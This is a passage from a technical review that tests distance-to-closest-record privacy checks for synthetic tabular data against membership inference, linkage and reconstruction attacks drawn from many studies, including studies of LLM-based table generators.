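Yao and colleagues trained ten TabDDPM models and ten ClavaDDPM models and generated one synthetic table from each. All 20 tables passed the DCR test. The researchers then ran membership attacks on 200 members and 200 non-members per table and counted how many members they identified before the first false positive. Using only the synthetic data, they identified more than 5% of the members for most tables and more than 10% for some. With access to the model, they identified more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM tables and for more than half of the ClavaDDPM tables.

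Five per cent of 200 is ten people. An attacker who guessed would name about one member before making a mistake, and would name ten in a row roughly once in 1,000 attempts. But an attacker who makes no mistakes among 200 non-members could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 1.5%, which would produce many false accusations in a large population with few members.

### Limits of the comparison

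Yao and colleagues conclude that DCR fails both as a pass-or-fail test and as a measure of how private a table is. The first conclusion is well supported, but only for the company version of the test, which is the only one they ran. They did not try the share of synthetic records closer to the training set than to the holdout set, or the ratio that Wang and colleagues use.

*ReMIA* (2026) describes another version of the test, which measures the share of training records that are closer to the synthetic table than to the holdout set. A share well above 50% is a warning sign. This version might have flagged some of the tables, because it checks every training record once, whereas the company test looks at the closest synthetic records. It would still have missed the person from "Holland-Netherlands", because that person is only one record in 1,000.

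The number of tables also makes the experiment look larger than it is. Within a setup, the training sets differ by at most one record, so thousands of passes in that setup are close to one result repeated. Counting the experiment as nine cases is safer.

The evidence against DCR as a continuous measure is weaker. For BayNet on the Adult data, Yao and colleagues plotted each target's AUC against the average distance from synthetic records to the training set. The AUC ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 and showed no relationship to distance. But the average distance could barely vary between targets. Half of the tables for every target come from the same 1,000 training records, and the other half come from sets in which one record has changed. Swapping one record affects only the synthetic records that had it as their nearest neighbour, which is about one row in a table of 1,000. If that row's distance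 goes from 2 to 3, the average rises by 0.001. Differences in average distance between targets were therefore mostly due to chance and couldn't predict which targets were exposed.

This shows that an average over the whole table can't identify vulnerable individuals. The average may still be useful for distinguishing a generator that protects privacy poorly from one that protects it well, which is what papers on new generators use it for.

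Another comparison by Yao and colleagues has a similar problem. For BayNet on the UK census, where 12% of the tables failed the stricter test, they found no meaningful difference between the attack's performance on all the tables and its performance on those that passed. A difference would have been hard to see because 88% of the tables are in both groups. Even if the attack had an AUC of 0.75 on the tables that passed and 1.0 on those that failed, its AUC for all of them would be only about 0.78. Comparing the tables that passed with those that failed would have been more informative.

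For the diffusion models, they calculated the correlation between a table's average distance and the share of members found without a false accusation:

| Generator | Attacker with synthetic data only | Attacker with the model |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| ClavaDDPM | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Larger distances are supposed to mean less risk, so a useful measure would give strongly negative correlations. None of these is strongly negative, and the largest, 0.47, is positive. But each correlation rests on only ten tables, so it would have to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to be statistically significant. The 0.47 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.23 to 0.85. The ten tables also come from one generator trained on similar data, so neither the distance nor the risk is likely to vary much between them.

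A data holder might also object that the attackers have too much reference data. Entrants in the contest could use 30 training sets of 20,000 transactions each, up to 600,000 real records in total, to look for members of one training set of 20,000. An insurer with one synthetic cancer table would have far less reference data.

Some newer attacks need less information. *TAMIS* (Andrey, 2025) attacks generators built on a network of related columns. It infers that network from the synthetic table alone, whereas an earlier attack had to train shadow models on reference data, and it performed as well as that attack or better. A white paper from the Vector Institute reports that membership attacks remain effective when the attacker has imperfect knowledge of the data or the model.

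In *FERMI*, Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026) instead give the attacker more information. They assume that the attacker's reference data include linked tables, such as other patients' prescriptions and lab results, but that the attacker has only a single row for the target. Learning from the linked tables increased the number of members found at a 10% false positive rate by up to 22% for attackers without the model and 53% for attackers with it. However, the reference data must come from the same population as the training set and have the same structure.

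Learning that a particular transaction in the Czech bank data was used for training reveals little about the client. The bank had about 5,300 clients and a million transactions. A random sample of 20,000 transactions contains nearly four per client on average, so most clients probably appear in every training set. The attacks still measure leakage from the generator, but the same leakage would do more harm in a table with one row per patient.

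### Where distance and attacks agree

Fantino and colleagues judged distance more favourably. They trained four generators on 30 random splits of three datasets: the Adult data, 2,294 records of US criminal defendants (COMPAS), and 1,000 German credit applicants. The generators were CTGAN, a related GAN called CTAB-GAN+, the variational autoencoder TVAE, and Mixup, which blends pairs of real records.

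They measured DCR as the share of synthetic records closer to the training set than to the holdout set. Because 80% of the data was used for training, about 80% would be expected by chance. They also computed NNDR and a related measure called privacy loss, then compared all three with the average AUC of four attacks. All three broadly rose with attack success. Mixup had the worst distance results and was the easiest to attack, with an AUC of up to 0.8 on the credit data. The AUC for the other generators stayed below 0.6 throughout.

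TVAE on the COMPAS data was an exception. Its NNDR and privacy loss suggested a high risk, but the attacks did little better than guessing. Fantino and colleagues think the distance measures indicated a high risk because TVAE had reproduced only part of the data. A distance test can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss leaks.

The agreement here between distance and attacks results partly from the experiment's design, as did the disagreement in the plot by Yao and colleagues. The four attacks were the plain distance to the nearest record, the Monte Carlo count, the synthetic data's density, and DOMIAS. All four test for an excess of synthetic records near the target, much as the distance measures do. The plain distance was usually the most successful. Fantino and colleagues left out shadow-model attacks, the kind that had succeeded on tables with good distance scores, because of the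 computation required.

This also explains how CTGAN can look safe in one study while an attack in the other reaches an AUC of 0.94 against one person. Fantino and colleagues pooled everyone in a dataset into a single AUC, which a few exposed people hardly affect. In the BayNet setup, suppose the 54 most exposed people had an average AUC of 0.9, the next 146 had 0.7, and the other 800 had 0.5. The overall average would be 0.55, and Fantino and colleagues treat an AUC below 0.6 as strong resistance. They recommend CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ as promising for sensitive data based on their pooled AUCs.

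Distance can also rank two generators correctly but miss that one of them leaks membership. One paper used DCR to argue that two diffusion models, TabDDPM and TabSyn, were both free of privacy problems, with TabSyn the safer of the two. In *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, Cheng and Bahmani (2025) then attacked both, with access to the models. TabSyn resisted the attack. For TabDDPM trained on records of online shoppers, the attack found 75.4% of the members at a 1% false positive rate. On a larger dataset of credit-card customers, it found only 5.7%, but this rose to 94.4% when they retrained the generator on as few records as the shopper data had.

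The attack had a large advantage because Cheng and Bahmani trained it on a labelled fifth of the generator's own members and non-members. TabSyn's good result may reflect a poor attack. The attack assumes that the model makes smaller errors on members, but TabSyn made slightly larger ones. Shafieinejad and colleagues also leave open whether poor attacks explain TabSyn's result in the contest, where most entrants concentrated on TabDDPM.

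### Synthetic patients made from their neighbours

Some methods for health data don't train a model at all. They pick a real patient as a seed, find the $k$ most similar patients, and combine their records into one synthetic patient. Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, attacked three methods of this kind:

- SMOTE picks a random point on the line between the seed and one of the neighbours.
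- Avatar takes a randomly weighted average of the neighbours, after compressing the columns into fewer dimensions to find them.
- Simulant fills each column with the value of a randomly chosen neighbour and adds a little noise.

Hospitals and government agencies use a commercial product based on Avatar. Researchers have used Avatar with $k = 2$ to release synthetic data on patients with multiple sclerosis, including the placebo group of a clinical trial. The paper that introduced the method claimed "no risk of reidentification" and gave distance measures as evidence.

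Lautraite and colleagues recalculated two of those measures, the hidden rate and local cloaking. Both are related to DCR but designed for this type of method, in which each synthetic record is made from a known real record, its seed. The hidden rate is the share of real patients whose closest synthetic record is not the one made from them. Local cloaking counts the synthetic records that are closer to a patient than the one made from that patient. High values are supposed to mean that nobody can link a synthetic record to its seed.

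They then tried to make the link. The simple approach is to match each synthetic record with the nearest real one. Their own attack reruns the method 200 times to see where the synthetic records from each real patient tend to land, and then asks whose cloud of points best explains the published record. The results for $k = 10$, in per cent, were:

| Data | Method | Hidden rate | Linked by nearest record | Linked by the new attack |
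|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours (449 records) | Avatar | 97.6 | 0.5 | 10.2 |
| | Simulant | 95.6 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| | SMOTE | 46.1 | 43.8 | 47.5 |
| HIV trial (2,139 records) | Avatar | 86.9 | 4.2 | 29.2 |
| | Simulant | 98.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| | SMOTE | 41.8 | 50.4 | 53.8 |
| Californian housing (20,640 records) | Avatar | 91.9 | 6.4 | 21.5 |
| | Simulant | 99.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| | SMOTE | 45.4 | 49.8 | 35.4 |

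Guessing would link about 0.2% of the tumour records and far fewer of the others. Distance is a fair measure of how easily SMOTE records can be linked, because they stay close to their seeds, and matching by distance beats the new attack on the housing data. Distance is badly misleading for Avatar. An Avatar record is an average of the seed's neighbours, so it may be some way from the seed but still in a predictable place. In the HIV data, matching by distance links 4% of the records and the new attack links 29%. Of the tenth of the new attack's links with the highest confidence, 54% were correct.

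The attacker in this test holds the entire original dataset, which Lautraite and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They also tested an attacker who has the synthetic table and one real record, and must find the synthetic record made from it. For Avatar, this attacker succeeded 17% of the time on the HIV data and 24% on the housing data, but under 3% on the tumour data.

Their membership attack trains a classifier on the scores of several existing attacks, most of them based on distance, together with the target's own record. The classifier can then treat a close match differently for typical and isolated patients. With $k = 10$ and a 10% false positive rate, it found roughly 50% to 70% of the members for SMOTE and Avatar, and about 20% for Simulant on the two medical datasets. It outperformed each of its component attacks.

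None of the attacks took more than an hour on a laptop, because these methods have no model to train, so the usual argument that trained attacks take too much computation doesn't apply here. But the membership attacker must already hold full records for everyone it is judging, because the simulated training sets come from that same pool of people.

The last attack reconstructs real patients from the synthetic table. With $k = 2$, every Avatar record lies on a straight line between two real patients. In an invented example, patient A is at (2, 2), B is at (6, 6) and C is at (6, 0). Synthetic records at (3, 3) and (5, 5) lie between A and B, and records at (4, 1) and (5, 0.5) lie between A and C. An attacker who draws a line through each pair of synthetic records finds that the lines cross at (2, 2), A's exact record. Almost any two lines cross in two dimensions, but unrelated lines hardly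 ever do in a table with ten columns, so a crossing there is a strong clue that the point is a real patient.

The attacker doesn't know which synthetic records share a line and has to guess from pairs that lie close together. On the tumour data, this produced roughly 1,600 candidates, of which 141 were correct reconstructions. Keeping only the points where lines crossed repeatedly left about 150 candidates, of which 122 were correct, or 27% of the original patients.

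For the same data and the same $k$, the hidden rate was 97.8%, and the typical patient had 69 synthetic records closer than their own. Both figures look reassuring because they measure the link between a synthetic record and its seed. The reconstruction attack recovers the neighbours whose values went into the record, a risk that neither figure measures.

Lautraite and colleagues take their results as further proof that distance measures give a false sense of privacy, but their figures are slightly more favourable to those measures. The hidden rate identified SMOTE as the most dangerous method on every dataset. It also correctly rated Simulant safer than Avatar on the two larger datasets, but got that order wrong on the tumour data. They didn't run the DCR release test, so the study adds evidence about distance as a measure of risk but not about that test.

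The reconstruction attack was much weaker on the other datasets. After filtering, it recovered 10 of the 2,139 HIV patients and 17 of the 20,640 housing records, and around 95% of its candidates were wrong. The tumour data may be unusually easy to attack because it has few patients and only ten columns. Lautraite and colleagues still decided not to publish the code for this attack, because synthetic health records are already public and nobody can recall every copy.

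## Experiments with planted leaks, and where distance does work

An attack on an ordinary generator shows only the minimum that a table leaks, since a better attack might find more. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a leak of known size and checking which measures detect it. In the simplest of these experiments, distance to the closest record detects the leak very well.

### Copying real records into the table

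Plasencia Palacios and colleagues make a "synthetic" table out of real records. They start with records held out of training, which behave like the output of a perfect generator because they come from the same population as the training set but reveal nothing about anyone in it. They then add copies of training records, from 0% to 100% of the training set in steps of 20%.

*ReMIA* uses a version in which the table stays the same size. A share $p$ of its rows are copies of training records and the rest are fresh records. The best an attacker can do is call a target a member if the table contains an exact copy. That identifies a share $p$ of the members and, if every record is unique, accuses no non-members. Members whose records were not copied left no trace, so the attacker can only guess about them. The highest possible AUC is therefore

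$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 0.6 when a fifth of the training set leaks.

The plain distance attack reaches this limit, because copied members are at distance zero and the other members are no closer to the table than non-members are. The design is as favourable to distance as an experiment can be, since the leak consists of exact copies and the other rows are perfectly realistic. A distance measure that failed here would be useless, but passing is only weak evidence that it would detect subtler leaks.

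### Overfitting a generator on purpose

The other design is closer to how leaks arise in practice. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues train a generator until its error on unseen records is as low as possible. They then train versions that overfit more and more, until that error is twice the minimum. They do this with Synthpop and RealTabFormer, which uses the language model GPT-2 to generate table rows. This design can show whether a measure rises with overfitting, but not whether it rises by the right amount, because the true size of the leak is unknown.

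Their DCR score counts the synthetic records that are unusually close to a real one, meaning that the distance falls within the closest 2% of distances between real records. The score is 0 if 2% of synthetic records are that close, as expected, and 1 if all of them are. The table below shows the scores at the highest planted risk, alongside three other measures: identical match share, which counts exact copies; DOMIAS, the density-ratio attack; and the linkability attack, an attempt to use the synthetic data to match two halves of a person's record.

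| Planted leak | Data | Identical match share | DCR | DOMIAS | Linkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training records copied | Adult | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| | Texas hospitals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| | 1940 US census | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| RealTabFormer, overfitted | Adult | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| | Texas hospitals | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| | 1940 US census | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
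| Synthpop, overfitted | Adult | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| | Texas hospitals | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 1940 US census | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With no planted risk, DCR was within 0.01 of zero in eight of these nine cases. Most of the measures rose roughly in line with the share of records copied.

DOMIAS almost completely missed the leak in the Texas data, even though every training record was in the table. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues suggest that the density estimate was too crude or that members and non-members were too alike. An attack with a better theory behind it can thus do much worse than looking for the nearest record.

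The RealTabFormer result on the Texas data is the best evidence for DCR. Only 2% of the synthetic records were exact copies, so a check for identical records would have found little. But the DCR score of 0.48 means that about half of the synthetic records were suspiciously close to a real patient's record, which is the kind of near copying DCR was designed to catch.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. If 87% of the Adult records were exact copies, those records were at distance zero, and DCR should have been at least 0.87 instead of 0.53. The census figures have the same problem. The two measures may have used different sets of real records, but the paper doesn't say so. DCR clearly rose with overfitting, but how much it should have risen is less certain.

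DCR also kept giving overfitted generators higher scores than well-trained ones when the researchers removed up to 10% of the real records, starting with the most unusual, and retrained the generators. DOMIAS became much less effective on all three datasets, and most of the other attacks did so on the Texas data. Distance can therefore detect a generator that copies ordinary people's records, if it copies enough of them.

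Plasencia Palacios and colleagues conclude that because the measures they tested largely agree, data holders might choose among them by robustness and speed, which favours distance. But they did not test the shadow-model attacks that worked where distance failed in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Even the smallest leak they planted was very large, at a fifth of the training set. DCR was also not always the fastest measure, taking 7 seconds on the Adult data compared with 2 seconds for DOMIAS.

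### A test that compares two synthetic tables

*ReMIA* proposes a test meant to be nearly as cheap as a distance measure but more sensitive. Its name stands for "relative membership inference attack", because the attacker guesses which of two training sets a record was in. It works as follows:

1. Take two separate groups of real records, which are the targets. If data are scarce, take a third group to be shared.
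2. Train the generator on the first group plus the shared records, and sample a synthetic table. Do the same with the second group plus the shared records.
3. Train a small neural network to tell which of the two tables a synthetic record came from. Continue until it is almost always right, with an AUC of 0.99.
4. Give the network the real targets and let it guess which training set each one was in. The AUC of these guesses is the score.

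Step 3 deliberately overfits the network. The two tables imitate the same population, so they differ mainly in small details. Most of those details are random, but some come from the particular people in each training set. If the network has learned any details of the second kind, it will do better than chance on the real targets.

A data holder with 2,000 records and no shared group would train the generator on 1,000 at a time. If half of each training set is shared, each set can have about 1,333 records.

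A real attacker is unlikely to have two such tables and know that each target was in exactly one of the training sets. The score therefore measures how much the generator's output depends on particular people, and isn't a direct estimate of anyone's chance of exposure. It also applies to two generators trained for the test, not to the table the data holder intends to publish.

The experiments used eleven generators on three datasets (Adult, the UK census and Californian housing), with 1,000 training records each. The DCR test measured the share of training records that are closer to the synthetic table than to the holdout set. A measure "detected" a risk if its score was above 50% in every repetition (usually four). The shadow-model attack took about 865 of the 882 hours of computing, even though it covered only seven generators and two target records per dataset (the most isolated record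 and one with median isolation).

| Measure | Risk detected | Generators trained | Extra real data, as a multiple of the training set | Other computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 3 of 33 | 1 | 1 | under 0.2 seconds |
| DOMIAS | 22 of 33 | 1 | 6 | 3–4 seconds |
| ReMIA, no shared records | 24 of 33 | 2 | 1 | 8–23 seconds |
| Shadow models, most isolated record | 19 of 21 | 1,200 | 20–74 | 16 seconds to 68 minutes |
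| Shadow models, median record | 9 of 21 | 1,200 | 20–74 | 16 seconds to 68 minutes |

A measure whose scores varied randomly around 50% would score above 50% four times in a row about once in 16 tries, or twice in 33, so chance can't explain most of the detections by DOMIAS or ReMIA. DCR detected only the largest leaks, but its three detections were probably real too, because its scores were 76% and 74% for BayNet on two of the datasets and 57% for Synthpop on one.

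ReMIA is only a partial substitute for shadow models. Its scores ranked generators and datasets in nearly the same order as DOMIAS (rank correlation 0.91) and in a broadly similar order to the shadow-model attack on median records (0.64). The correlation with the attack on isolated records was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. On the housing data, ReMIA gave CTGAN a score of 0.51, while the shadow-model attack on the most isolated record had an AUC of 0.87, so a data holder who relied on ReMIA would have missed the risk to that record.

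Both studies come largely from Aindo, a synthetic data vendor. All three ReMIA researchers work there, as do several from the planted-leak study, and one person worked on both. In the survey by Ganev and De Cristofaro, Aindo offered a distance measure but no differential privacy, so a conclusion in favour of distance suits the company. The ReMIA results count against DCR, although they favour the company's own replacement. They also show a weakness in Aindo's generator, against which the shadow-model attack on the most isolated housing record had an AUC of 0.88.

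### Why inaccurate data can look safe

DCR scores in the ReMIA experiments were often far below 50%, which seems odd if 50% means no leak. These are the results for the Adult data. The last column is the AUC of a classifier trained to tell synthetic records from real ones, so 0.5 means realistic data and 1 means obviously fake data. The researchers measured this AUC on larger samples than they used for the other columns.

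| Generator | DCR share | ReMIA | Attack on most isolated record | Real or synthetic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes, $\varepsilon$ = 10 | 0.7% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| CTGAN | 12.5% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| ARF (random forests) | 19.7% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| PrivBayes, $\varepsilon$ = 1,000 | 34.0% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Aindo | 47.8% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Synthpop | 56.6% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
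| BayNet | 76.4% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

This version of the test compares how close synthetic records and holdout records are to each training record. Holdout records are real, so they are about as close to a training record as other real records usually are. CTGAN's records are distorted and tend to be far from all real records. For about seven out of eight training records, no synthetic record was closer than the nearest holdout record. CTGAN passes easily because its output is poor, even though it leaks some information about who was in the training set.

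Suppose a person's nearest holdout record is 0.10 away (the numbers are invented). The nearest synthetic record is 0.20 away if the generator trains without this person and 0.14 away if it trains with them. Training on the person brings the nearest synthetic record 30% closer, which an attacker might be able to exploit. But 0.14 is still more than 0.10, so the test counts the person as safe.

The 50% baseline is right only for a generator whose records are as realistic as the holdout set. In the most extreme case, a generator's share might be 5% if it leaked nothing and 40% if it leaked a lot, and it would pass either way. Ties lower the share further. On the UK census data, which have only categorical columns, even a perfect generator could score below 50%.

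DCR also did poorly at detecting blurred copies of real records. Another ReMIA experiment added noise to every column of each training record instead of generating new records. Once the noise moves a record further from its original than the nearest holdout record is, DCR doesn't flag it, although every row still derives from a real person. The shadow-model attack on the most isolated record detected more of the leak than either ReMIA or DOMIAS.

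The company version of the DCR test has the same weakness, as the unrealistic records from IndHist showed. The score used by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues shows how far this can go. Its lowest possible value is

$$\frac{0 - 0.02}{1 - 0.02} = -0.0204$$

which means that no synthetic record is close to a real one, although a perfect generator would have 2% that close. PATE-GAN, which satisfies differential privacy, had exactly this score on all three datasets, both at the strictest setting and at $\varepsilon$ = 100. Loosening the privacy protection made no difference to the score because the data were too unrealistic to be near anyone. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues recognise this and leave their two differentially private generators out of most of their discussion.

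Two other forms of the test avoid the bias. One is the share of synthetic records closer to the training set than to the holdout set. A record's distortion is the same relative to both sets, so the expected share doesn't change. The other is the ratio that Wang and colleagues use, which avoids the bias because both of its distances are measured to the same synthetic table. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.14/0.20 = 0.7, a clear warning. The threshold attack compares members with non-members in the same way, so its AUC also has a fair baseline.

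Raw distance and the ratio gave very different results when Wang and colleagues trained six generators on 40,000 New York taxi trips. At the 5th percentile, a training record was 0.118 from the nearest synthetic record for a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical model, and 0.003 for the diffusion model TabDDPM. Raw distance therefore makes the copula look almost 40 times safer. But the copula's output resembled less than 1% of the real trips, compared with 69% for TabDDPM, and the nearest real trips were only 0.003 apart. The ratios were 1.001 and 1.006, so neither generator showed signs of overfitting at that percentile.

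At very small percentiles, the copula's ratio fell below 1, while the ratios for the other five models stayed close to 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the copula is vulnerable to membership attacks and that the others appear robust. This reverses the ranking by raw distance, but it is weak evidence of a leak. A very small percentile depends on a handful of trips, and the copula mainly stores the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns, so it has little capacity to memorise individual trips. Running an attack on those few trips would help show whether the copula leaks their membership.

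### Distance beside other attacks

A fair baseline doesn't guarantee that distance is a good attack. To compare it with other attacks, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran eight attacks against nine generators on 57 datasets in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*. They trained each generator five times per dataset, producing 2,565 synthetic tables. The attacker had the synthetic table and some reference data, but knew nothing about the generator.

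The table gives each attack's average rank, where 1 is best. The ranks go up to 11 because the comparison also included three combinations of attacks.

| Attack | How it scores a target | Average rank by AUC | Average rank by members found at a 1% false positive rate | Tables where it had the best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPI | Synthetic against reference records among the nearest neighbours | 5.5 | 4.9 | 11% |
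| DCR | Distance to the nearest synthetic record | 5.7 | 5.6 | 12% |
| DOMIAS | Ratio of densities | 6.0 | 5.4 | 9% |
| Classifier | Resemblance to synthetic rather than reference records | 6.2 | 5.7 | 11% |
| Gen-LRA | Effect of the target on the likelihood of nearby synthetic records | 6.5 | 6.1 | 11% |
| Monte Carlo | Count of synthetic records within a radius | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6% |
| LOGAN | Like the classifier, but using part of a GAN | 6.9 | 6.5 | 7% |
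| DCR-Diff | Distance adjusted by the distance to reference data | 7.8 | 6.4 | 11% |

Plain distance to the closest record (DCR) came second by AUC and third at a low false positive rate. It had the best AUC more often than any other method, though only on about one table in eight. The differences between the leading attacks are small compared with the standard errors of around 0.4, so the order could easily change in another benchmark. Still, DCR is among the better attacks of this kind, although it doesn't use the reference data.

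The adjusted distance had a surprisingly poor AUC, given how much calibration helped Chen and colleagues with faces. This may be because the formula printed in the paper subtracts the distance to the reference data from the score when it should add it, which would penalise isolated people twice. If the code did the same, the result doesn't show whether the adjustment is useful.

No attack was best everywhere. On one example dataset, many pairs of attacks classified 20% to 40% of the people differently. An audit that uses only one attack may therefore miss a person whom another attack would identify.

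### Combining attacks

If no single attack is reliably best, an attacker can use several at once. Ward and colleagues tried taking a plain or weighted average of the eight scores, and letting each attack vote on whether a target was a member. None of these methods needs examples of known members.

The combinations had average ranks by AUC between 3.7 and 4.3, ahead of every individual attack. A randomly chosen combination beat a randomly chosen individual attack on 90.6% of the tables. Each combination had the top AUC on fewer than 10% of the tables, but the combinations seldom did badly. That matters to an attacker or auditor who can't tell in advance which attack will work.

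The weighted average had an unfair advantage because Ward and colleagues chose its weights according to how often each attack had won in the same benchmark. The vote used no such information and did almost as well, so the benefit of combining attacks doesn't depend on the weights.

Leaving out one attack at a time showed how much each contributed to the combination. Removing DCR reduced performance the most, both by AUC and at a 1% false positive rate. Removing DPI, the best single attack, had less effect, probably because several of the other attacks compare synthetic with reference data in similar ways and can partly replace one another, while distance adds different information. Performance improved noticeably once a combination had about seven attacks and levelled off at around eleven, when most additions were the same attacks with different settings.

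Synth-MIA similarly concludes that a suite of attacks shows the trade-off between quality and privacy better than other measures do, but isn't guaranteed to find a generator's greatest vulnerability. Neither suite includes shadow-model attacks, so all eight attacks could give a good result and still miss someone like the isolated person in the housing data.

### Linked tables

Distance works less well when a person's information is spread over several tables, such as one for customers and one for their transactions. *Finding Connections* tests an attack called MT-MIA on such data. The attack trains a neural network on the synthetic database to compress each customer's main record and linked records into a short list of numbers. The attacker then converts the target's records the same way and measures the distance to the nearest synthetic customer.

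MT-MIA is therefore still a distance attack and changes only what it measures distance between. Comparing it with the plain attack shows how much the plain attack loses by using the original columns. The table shows the best runs against the diffusion model ClavaDDPM, trained on 1,000 people or other units per dataset. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the share of members found with no false positives.

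| Data | Original main record | Learned, main record | Learned, linked records | Learned, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian census | 0.78, 0% | 0.77, 0% | 0.65, 18% | 0.75, 3% |
| Airbnb | 0.78, 0% | 0.79, 0% | 0.53, 0% | 0.80, 0.2% |
| Airline customers | 0.69, 6% | 0.71, 36% | 0.50, 0.2% | 0.66, 16% |

The plain distance has an AUC equal to or slightly higher than the combined version's on two of the three datasets. But on two of the three, it identified no members without also making a false accusation, and on the other it identified far fewer than MT-MIA. In the Californian data, using the linked records gave a lower AUC but identified 18% of the members with no false accusations. Choosing by AUC alone would therefore favor the attack that can't identify anyone with confidence.

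An attacker wouldn't know in advance which learned version works best. The combined version is the safer choice, although it lost much of the signal in two of the datasets. MT-MIA's advantage also depends on the generator. RealTabFormer reproduced the links between tables poorly, and on its data MT-MIA did no better than the single-table attacks.

*Finding Connections* also constructs a leak that distance between individual records misses entirely. Every customer in the training set has 100 transactions and every other customer has one, but the values in the records follow the same distribution. MT-MIA has an AUC of 0.999 on this data. The example shows that the number of linked records can matter, but the attack has detected a difference between two populations and would work just as well if the generator had memorised no one.

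### Tables written by foundation models

With some newer generators, the data holder puts real rows into the prompt of a large pretrained model and asks for more rows like them, instead of training a model on the private table. This is attractive when there are only a few dozen records, but the prompt contains each one word for word, so the model could copy it.

Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, tested three such models on 35 datasets, each with 32 to 128 real rows. Two were language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B, and the third was TabPFN v2, a model built for tables. They ran 13 attacks, including distance attacks, and kept the highest AUC. LLaMA averaged 0.67, TabPFN 0.62 and GPT-4o mini 0.59, compared with 0.58 for CTGAN and 0.83 for SMOTE.

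Taking the best of 13 results makes every generator look leakier than it is. With only 32 members, the best of 13 independent attacks that guessed at random would have an average AUC between 0.58 and 0.59, even with many non-members. With 128 members, it would be about 0.54. Real attacks overlap, so the effect is smaller. It could still account for much of CTGAN's 0.58 and part of the apparent rise in leakage as tables get smaller, but it can't account for SMOTE's result.

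Byun and colleagues don't report the distance attacks separately, so we can't tell from the benchmark how those attacks rank against the others. The benchmark does allow a rough comparison with a release test, because on the four datasets that leaked most, they varied the prompt for LLaMA and also recorded the proportion of synthetic records "closer to real", apparently meaning closer to the training data than to the holdout data.

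| Prompt | Best attack's AUC | Closer to the real data |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.81 | 78% |
| Smaller batches of 10 rows | 0.70 | 73% |
| No summary statistics | 0.88 | 78% |
| Less random output | 0.81 | 76% |
| Intermediate randomness | 0.82 | 78% |

The proportion of close records was lowest for the safest prompt, so it reflected the largest improvement. But removing the summary statistics didn't change the proportion, although it made the best attack noticeably stronger. Smaller batches seem to help mainly because the model produces fewer rare values. For records with rare values, the best attack's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.74, while the proportion of close records fell by only about six percentage points.
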